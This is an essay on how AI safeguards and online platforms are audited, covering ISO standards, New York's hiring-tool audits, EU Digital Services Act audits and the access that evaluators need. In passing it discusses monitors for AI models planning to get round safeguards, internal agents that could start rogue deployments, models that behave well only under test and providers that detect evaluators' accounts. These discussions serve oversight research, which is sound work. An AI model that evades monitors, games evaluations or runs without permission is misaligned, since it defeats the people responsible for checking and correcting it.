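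ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. Using an outside standard partly avoids the circularity of a company setting its own criteria, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not address whether a particular safeguard works. A company could appoint an owner for its filter, log the errors and review them every month while the filter missed half of all dangerous requests. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article that uses an audit approach from the accounting firm KPMG, acknowledges this limit. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for auditing these management systems but does not cover individual AI systems. The article concludes that neither standard alone can provide the assurance that the EU's AI Act requires. ICAEW takes a similar view of ISO/IEC 27001,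 the equivalent standard for information security, saying that companies must first convert it into specific control objectives.

Comparing a company's safeguards with best practice avoids the need for an absolute limit, and it can expose a company that does less than its rivals. But even the best available filter may not be safe enough. If every company's filter fails against the same kind of attack, every company still passes. Comparison also requires a common test. Meta's refusal rate and Anthropic's fall in interruptions measure different things, so an auditor can't use them to rank the two safeguards.

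A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For Fable 5, the argument might be that the task list covers the main routes to a weapon, that the filter catches those tasks under realistic attack, that Opus 5 cannot do them, and that Anthropic quickly closes the accounts of people who keep trying. Each step becomes a criterion, and together the criteria cover the whole set of measures better than any of the other sources does. But the company normally writes the case, and an auditor who checks only the steps in it can miss a risk the company left out, such as theft of the model's weights. A safety case also cannot establish what "safe enough" means, so it works best when someone other than the company has set that level.

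### Where the EU's standards stand

Harmonised standards, drafted by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply criteria that companies did not write for themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law.

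The first standard written to support the AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An auditor can use it to check how a company organises its work, but not to decide whether a hiring tool's safeguards leave an acceptable risk. The standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come then. The risk management standard matters most, because Article 9 lets the provider choose the metrics and thresholds. None of these standards will directly settle the criteria for Anthropic's filter, since they support the rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models.

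To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that a draft could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation had a positive outcome. Their experts would then address comments from the consultation in the next version, so companies may have to work with a first edition that has known, unresolved objections. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the process is more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for audits because, under ISAE 3000, experts' criteria are presumed suitable only if the experts followed a transparent process.

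### A fixed metric in New York City

New York City avoided the problem of vague criteria by writing a metric into its rules. Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

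The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

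For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report may mean that the employer has no such software, believes its software is exempt, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

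Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The other 97.7% met that threshold, although the paper also gives this figure as 96%. Employers may have published selectively. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less flattering results in a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*. Of the 116 audits they collected from 44 reports, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, which counted ratios rather than audits. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits.

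More seriously, auditors did not apply the metric in the same way. No group can have a higher selection rate than the most selected group, so an impact ratio can never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. The metric therefore failed the reliability test in practice, even though calculating it takes only one division.

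The metric was also incomplete because 83% of the audits included applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift the results. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example above, 100 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's selection rate between 20% and 70%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio would be between 0.4 and 1.4. Under this extreme assumption about the unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios in the study could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

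Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers pool their data with data from other users of the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random.

The city's enforcement did not correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit of DCWP in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. Timko and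 Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out these audits itself, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations, so nobody knows how many were real.

New York's experience still supports using precise metrics. Gerchick and colleagues could spot an impossible ratio just by reading a report, whereas no outsider could check a promise of "appropriate safeguards" that way. But a legislature that sets a metric must also specify who is covered, which data count, how to treat missing data, and what result is unacceptable. Local Law 144 let employers decide who was covered and did not define an unacceptable result.

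### Is it too early to audit?

If auditors can disagree about a single division, having them judge a frontier model may seem premature. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, records industry groups' earlier concerns about AI audits. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, considered it premature to mandate independent ones. HRPA, writing about employment, objected that there were no mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias and fairness. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

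NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards but still favoured required evaluations where the risk warranted them, reasoning that independent evaluations check false claims and that requiring them encourages people to build better methods. Compact makes the same case from the auditor's side, arguing that auditors can already examine how a company develops and monitors a system, test whether it withstands attacks, and compare its outputs across scenarios. The auditing profession stands to gain from this advice. Compact also admits that tailoring criteria to each system can make audits inconsistent, and recommends that auditors publish how they chose their criteria.

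Cotra (2026), who wants more outside scrutiny, makes the most serious version of the objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but speaks only for herself. Writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, she considers it valuable for outsiders to verify companies' commitments and judge their safety cases, but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

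She first argues that the claims themselves are too general to verify or disprove. She adds that no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions about loss of control. There are also no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. No one can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce far more capable systems.

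Cotra wants standards that are enforced across the industry and internationally. But she argues that people cannot discuss them sensibly until they share an understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works. She therefore thinks outside investigators should spend their time producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for inventive ways to test them, instead of working through the claims in a company's safety case.

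They should also publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's methods and find out whether they work, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid development, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some material will stay unpublished because of trade secrets and limited staff time. In its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

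Cotra and the trade groups draw opposite conclusions from the lack of established standards. Several industry commenters in NTIA's record preferred that companies assess themselves, which would produce little of the public evidence that Cotra says standards depend on.

Her argument is strongest for broad claims. Nobody can yet rewrite "our model will not try to escape human control" as a claim that 50 testers could disprove, because the model might behave well only during the test. But testers can attack the biology filter and count how often they succeed, even though the link between their success and a real weapon remains uncertain. Delaying audits of measures like this filter until the science of loss of control matures would be a mistake.

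Local Law 144 partly supports the reply that audits help standards form. Gerchick and colleagues used the published reports to draw up ten recommendations for future laws, including a central public archive, a standard format and a version number for each tool. They could do this only because the law required publication; an audit that stays confidential contributes nothing to a standard, however good it is. Even then, the researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, and employers had overwritten some of them with newer ones.

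The auditors hired under the White House accord could begin by giving opinions on narrow claims that a test can disprove. On loss of control, they would do better to publish their findings without an opinion.

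## What the audits of large online platforms showed

In Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU required yearly audits of risk mitigation on large online platforms before anyone had agreed how to judge that mitigation. The first reports came out at the end of 2024. Two rounds and part of a third are now complete, and together they are the largest trial so far of auditing risk mitigation without agreed benchmarks.

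The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national regulators that enforce the Act together with the European Commission, describes these duties in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 requires a service to assess the systemic risks that arise from its design and use, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or public health. The service must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. Under Article 37, it must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance and publish the audit report. If the auditor's opinion is not positive,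 the auditor recommends improvements and the service reports on how it will respond.

### What the rules ask of auditors

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. An auditor must try to reach a conclusion on each obligation with reasonable assurance. The conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the platform meets dozens of other obligations. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

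Article 14 of the Regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the platform addressed each risk before and after introducing them. An auditor therefore cannot just confirm that a platform has a policy against hate speech. But the Regulation does not specify how large an effect is enough or how to separate that effect from other causes. If reports of hate speech fell by a fifth after a platform introduced a new filter, the filter might have worked, or users might have given up reporting.

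Article 10 makes the check easier to avoid. It requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor itself. Auditors must always analyse information about algorithmic systems, but need to test the systems only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

### The first round

Nineteen services published audit reports in the first round, and three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the audits. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, written for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory. He found that the checks on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act were mostly procedural. Auditors looked at whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a measure and kept its paperwork in line with the Act. Most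 of their conclusions were positive or positive with comments, and in the comments they generally asked for clearer policies or better records.

The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature requires its own risk assessment. None of them named a feature that should have had one. To do that, they would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

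Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds a similar reluctance in the audit criteria. In its report on Facebook, EY copied the text of the law into the space for criteria and added Meta's own definition where there was one. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Article 38 of the Act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Facebook's setting for this did not last. EY did not mention the problem, probably because it had never worked out whether the law requires the setting to last.

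The audit did at least disclose Meta's definitions. Facebook counts handling a complaint within 72 hours as "timely". Users reach its threshold for "frequently" posting clearly illegal content at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, a criticism he could make only because the audit had disclosed the number.

The auditors were most cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give an opinion or any other assurance on how the platform's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, as did Deloitte about LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended, which Holznagel takes as a reason to test them. EY did examine the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system, which selects videos for each user, and confirmed that the main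 parameters matched the published ones. This check can establish that YouTube described its system accurately, but not that the system now promotes fewer harmful videos.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on narrower duties, including the ban on showing minors advertising based on profiling. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors relied on the usual techniques of ISAE 3000, which suit systems that change little, whereas recommender systems react to each user. Platforms' own explanations can also mislead. The paper cites research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues propose testing the algorithms with simulated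 users.

Auditors differed even on simple duties, such as platforms' duty to let users declare that a post is commercial. *DSA Audits*, the DSA Observatory's comparison of eight platforms popular with influencers, found that all eight passed on this duty, although their auditors had apparently understood it differently.

Four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), all under investigation by the Commission, received disclaimers of opinion on Articles 34 and 35. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on an obligation under investigation. EY left out 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason.

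### X and its two auditors

FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave negative conclusions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1), even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. No other auditor gave a negative conclusion on risk management in the first round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have assessed data risks separately but could not produce the assessment.

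FTI also objected to how X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X counted the policy only as a mitigation measure, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up added to the risk. Auditors of AI safeguards should likewise ask whether a safeguard creates risks of its own, since Anthropic's biology filter, for example, also withholds help from doctors.

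Even FTI did not assess whether X's mitigation measures reduced harm. Albert describes the failings FTI reported as procedural. Holznagel adds that X may have complied less than other platforms, so X's poor result does not prove that FTI was stricter than other auditors, although FTI was more willing to reach a conclusion.

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on risk management. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

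*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). It gives 51 conclusions of "positive" or "positive with comments". For another 14 requirements, such as the duty to suspend repeat offenders, X had reported no relevant cases, so BDO assessed only the design of the process.

BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the ten gaps, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. This appears to conflict with the Delegated Regulation, which allows a negative opinion only when at least one conclusion is negative. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), auditors who faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Someone comparing only the overall results would think X had done worse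 than Facebook, even though the auditors left the hardest questions unanswered in both cases.

The Commission has since given X less freedom to ignore an auditor. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. X then promised to change its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. An external auditor will assess those changes, and X must fully implement any recommendations (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act*). The Commission could require the same when it closes its investigation of X's systemic risks.

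### The auditors' reasons

The auditors' best argument is that nobody had told them what counts as compliance with Article 35. If EY had invented a threshold for "effective", Deloitte might have chosen another, and neither would have had the authority of a legislature. The Delegated Regulation refers auditors to the platforms' benchmarks, and they could proceed without suitable criteria only because the law required the audits. BDO warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques, including benchmarks, could produce materially different results.

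Holznagel replies that auditors can use a platform's benchmarks for metrics, but not to decide what the law means. Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether the platform complies with the Act, so they have to interpret the Act. He accepts that they would disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks their competing interpretations would help everyone reach a consensus. He has the better legal argument, but until that consensus formed, a platform's audit result would depend partly on which firm it hired.

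The standard can be applied. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, European Commission officials used the same standard, "reasonable, proportionate and effective", to judge Temu's measures against illegal products. However, the Commission has investigative powers that auditors lack, and its finding was only preliminary.

Most auditors disclaimed a conclusion on Article 35(1) where the Commission was investigating the platform and gave mostly favourable conclusions elsewhere. The lack of benchmarks is also an argument against this approach, because if nobody can say what makes a measure effective, an auditor has no better basis for a positive conclusion than for a negative one. Had the auditors taken this problem seriously, they would have disclaimed a conclusion for every platform and published only their findings.

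For platforms under investigation, the auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. BDO wrote that it had too little documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria to identify all the risks or design its procedures. EY had confirmed that Meta cooperated fully, so EY did not lack access to the company. The Delegated Regulation allows an auditor to report without a conclusion, but Holznagel points out that nothing in Article 37 exempts a duty from audit because a regulator is investigating it. He argues that an investigation should itself give the auditor reasonable doubts, which require tests under Article 10.

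On this reading, an investigation means more work for the auditor. This reading also fits the Regulation better. The exception is for auditors who could not reach reasonable assurance, and BDO did not test the ten provisions at all. Albert adds that investigations and appeals can last for years, and that auditors who follow the industry's guidance could stay silent throughout.

Albert suspects that the auditors also fear liability. An auditor who clears a platform shortly before the Commission finds a breach may face legal claims or professional sanctions. The risk is real, but auditors provide reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and they can limit their liability. BDO, for example, disclaimed responsibility to anyone but X, as far as the law allows.

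Disclaiming an opinion also makes it harder to learn how well such audits work. KPMG disclaimed an opinion on AliExpress's risk management in the first round, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). If KPMG had given an opinion, it might have been wrong, but others could now compare it with the Commission's decision.

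### The rise in positive opinions

The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG, which audits platforms itself, calculated that the share of positive conclusions across all obligations rose from 72% to 79%, while positive conclusions with comments fell from 17% to 15% and negative ones from 11% to 6%. Most overall opinions were still negative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports negative opinions for 19 services, a fully positive one for the adult site Stripchat, and a positive one with comments for Snapchat.

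Some of the improvement is probably real, because platforms do fix specific faults that auditors point out. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* (Broughton Micova, 2024) gives two examples from the first round. LinkedIn promised to correct the information it gave users about removed content, and Meta added missing accuracy measures to its transparency reports before the audit came out. In the second round, no auditor gave a negative conclusion on the duties to explain recommender systems and offer users a choice. A year earlier, 13% to 25% of conclusions on the various parts of those duties had been negative.

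But the totals can also improve when platforms change nothing. KPMG's three shares add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG seems to have left out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors reach 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative, and the next year reach no conclusion on two of those 11 obligations, the negative share falls from 11% to 9.2% (9 of 98). X's change of auditor had this effect, because BDO reached no conclusion on the two risk management obligations for which FTI's conclusions had been negative.

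The group of services also changed. Four were new, including Stripchat, which had only positive conclusions. The auditors of Stripchat and Wikipedia gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article, so a single judgement can count several times. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round but had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in the second.

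Most importantly, the average covers duties that have little to do with reducing risk. KPMG's results for individual duties in the second round vary widely:

| Duty under the DSA | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
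| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Mitigate the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify people promptly of decisions on content they reported, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

The figures for mitigation correspond to 7, 10, 2 and 4 of the 23 services. Fewer than a third of the services received a clean result on mitigation, the duty that matters most here, and the average gives the duty to store documents the same weight as the duty to reduce risk.

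Auditors gave negative conclusions almost five times as often on notifications as on mitigation. This is probably because they can prove that a notification was late or missing by checking a sample of records, whereas Article 35, which covers mitigation, gives them nothing so definite to check. It is possible but less likely that platforms are better at reducing systemic risks than at answering people who report content. The share of negative conclusions on notifications rose from 15% to 43% between the rounds, so the overall trend also hides duties on which platforms did worse.

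A measure can receive a favourable conclusion on Article 35 without having worked. The rise in positive audit opinions is better evidence that platforms have learned to document their compliance than that their users are safer. KPMG reports that platforms still struggle to link their mitigation measures to measurable controls. Without measurements, an auditor can hardly make the before-and-after comparison that Article 14 requires. *From first to second iteration*, a review by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD of what platforms reported about elections and public debate, found no substantive change in the second year.

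### The third round

The third round is incomplete. Some services had not yet published when Scott and Jahangir reviewed the reports on 1 December 2026. They warn that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

The main change is that auditors now have a benchmark for one topic, the protection of minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that spell out a duty in Article 28 of the Act. Compact explains that under the guidelines a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient, and settings such as location tracking should be off by default. The guidelines are not binding, but Compact suggests that platforms could use them on a "comply or explain" basis and that auditors could challenge the explanations. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own procedures with the guidelines.

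Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. In the first round, auditors rarely judged whether a particular measure was good enough. Such judgements depend on the auditor's willingness to make them as well as on the guidelines. FTI had reached the same result a year earlier, for a period that KPMG places before the guidelines became the main benchmark.

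Some companies still report how much they do instead of what it achieves. TikTok stated that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. If they were only a tenth, the measure would look much less effective.

The same audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT must comply with the additional duties by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Its first audit report is due about a year later under the timetable in the Delegated Regulation. For that report, OpenAI's auditor will have to decide whether ChatGPT's measures against systemic risks are effective.

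### Attempts to supply benchmarks

Researchers at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, have been trying to define good mitigation since 2023. Broughton Micova, its academic co-director, drafted benchmarks for terrorist content. She argues that a platform needs targets both for preventing people from seeing such content and for protecting fundamental rights, because it could meet the first kind by deleting lawful posts. She also wants platforms to disclose their dealings with law enforcement.

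When Broughton Micova compared the first published reports with these benchmarks, she found too little detail to tell whether platforms met them. Many platforms use shared databases of known terrorist material or buy detection services from other companies, but the reports did not show how much they relied on these. If several platforms use the same database, a gap in it affects all of them, and an audit of one company may miss the wider weakness. EY did publish some of Meta's and Google's benchmarks for enforcing their terms proportionately, but Broughton Micova describes these as intentions and definitions, not specific targets. She thinks auditors will push platforms to meet clearer expectations if regulators or others set them.

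The European Board for Digital Services is best placed to set them. Article 35 requires it to publish a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks and the best practices for mitigating them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), written for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), examined the first report and found that the Board had listed measures without considering whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective. The Board declined to call the measures best practices, or even good practices, and stated that nothing in the report assessed compliance.

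Watolla also criticises the Board for ignoring risks that have not yet materialised. This is less convincing, because the sentence she quotes seems to mean the opposite, that the report gives no overview of risks that have materialised. Her main criticism does not depend on this point.

She also shows why the Board cannot just add up the platforms' own assessments. Snapchat rates the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. Before mitigation, Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4, and copyright and similar infringements at tier 2. After mitigation, it put all three at tier 2. Meta assigned these ratings itself, so an auditor who used them for the before-and-after comparison would be measuring the company's confidence in its safeguards.

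The Board adopted a second report on 1 July 2026, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), an announcement by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Watolla's April critique concerns only the first report.

The Board's reports matter to auditors because the Delegated Regulation lists them among the outside signs that can give rise to reasonable doubts. If the Board recommended practices instead of only cataloguing them, a platform's failure to follow one would give the auditor a reason to test the platform's algorithms and a standard for judging the results.

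## What auditors need to see

The auditors of large platforms worked mainly from documents, which limited what they could conclude. Auditors of AI safeguards face the same limit, because each claim about a safeguard needs a particular kind of access. The invented claims below start with the shallowest kind:

| Access | Claim that needs it | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The biology filter blocks no more than 5% of ordinary clinical questions | A laboratory copy may lack the settings and routing that users meet |
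| The model without its safeguards | Opus 5 is a safe fallback because it cannot do the dangerous tasks | A refusal looks the same whether the model is unable or unwilling |
| Internal reasoning and weights | A monitor that reads Fable 5's reasoning would notice a plan to get round a safeguard | Users generally see a summary of the reasoning at most |
| Usage and incident logs | Anthropic closes the accounts of people who keep asking for weapons help within a day | Only the logs record who kept trying and when the company acted |
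| Documents | Anthropic set its limit on failures before it saw the results | Dated drafts and minutes establish the order of events |
| Staff | The safety team can stop a release | A written rule does not reveal whether anyone would dare to use it |
| Models in use only inside the company | Monitoring would stop an AI agent from misusing the company's own computers | Outsiders can reach neither the model nor the systems it works in |

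Auditors with deeper access still need shallower access. For example, an auditor who had Fable 5's weights but no logs could not find out whether Anthropic closes accounts on time. Brundage and colleagues want access in proportion to the audit's scope and level of assurance, so an auditor should start from the claims being audited and ask for the access needed to check each one. Access that is hard to get can still yield weak evidence. Few outsiders are allowed to interview a company's staff, yet the PCAOB's standard ranks asking staff as the weakest method. Interviews are most useful for finding out which records to request.

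An auditor needs access to the model without its filter to measure what the filter achieves. Suppose 4 of 50 testers get usable help from the model with the filter on. If 40 get it with the filter off, the filter blocks most of that help. If only 5 do, the model offers little help even without the filter, so the filter adds almost nothing. An auditor with access only to the public product sees 4 out of 50 in both cases.

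It also matters which version of a model auditors see. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. Early checkpoints can reveal what a model can do, but not how well it resists misuse once the company adds filters.

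Auditors can use documents to review how a company designed its tests. Such a review can expose a test that measures the wrong thing but not a mistake in how the company ran it, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. To find those mistakes, auditors have to rerun the test, and they may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult to arrange.

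Models can also cause harm before a company releases them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the AI agents they used internally. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (agents running without the company's permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down. An auditor who saw only public products could not have investigated this risk.

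### What the EU can demand

Auditors mostly have to negotiate access, but the European Commission can compel it when it evaluates general-purpose models under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. Under Article 2, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider must remove any constraint that would materially impede it. The Commission can ask for more than the API:

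- With the weights, testers can retrain the model to stop refusing and find out what it could do for someone who stole it.
- With the source code, they can check that the filter covers every route to the model and what the software does with a flagged request. Okonkwo and colleagues had only the API's model label to go by.
- With access to the hosting infrastructure, they can confirm that the version under test is the one customers use.
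- If they can inspect and change the system's state during a conversation, they can switch off one safeguard, resume from the same point and find out which of several safeguards stopped the answer.
- With the access that employees have, they can reach unreleased models and internal tools.

The Commission may also set minimum speed and capacity, which matter when failures are rare. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. That takes a month at 100 requests a day, or 50 minutes at one per second.

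Article 2 also lets the Commission require the provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' requests might train its filter on them, and the filter would then work better against the testers than against anyone else. The provider might also recognise the Commission's account and apply stricter safeguards to it than to other users.

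However, some safeguards depend on logs. If Anthropic finds persistent attackers by counting flagged requests across an account, turning off logging would also turn off this safeguard, and the Commission would test a weaker system than the one in use. The Commission could avoid this by testing these safeguards with logging on and keeping a separate set of requests for tests with logging off.

Article 2 covers access by the Commission, which can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. An auditor hired by a company cannot invoke Article 2 and has only the access its contract provides.

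### Embedded assessment

The contracts that grant the most access are recent. They provide for embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get nearly the same access as employees over an extended period. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it worked from redacted and unredacted drafts and from further evidence that Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under narrower terms. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its check. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto limits what readers can infer from a series of reviews,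 because they see only those the company allowed. New York's audits of hiring tools had the same problem when clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced different terms on 15 October. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted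 content.

Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose expertise is more relevant to the biology filter than METR's. An auditor of that filter would need to know biology and have access as deep as METR's.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered agreements with four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers.

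| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Anthropic likens the arrangement to resident bank examiners | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
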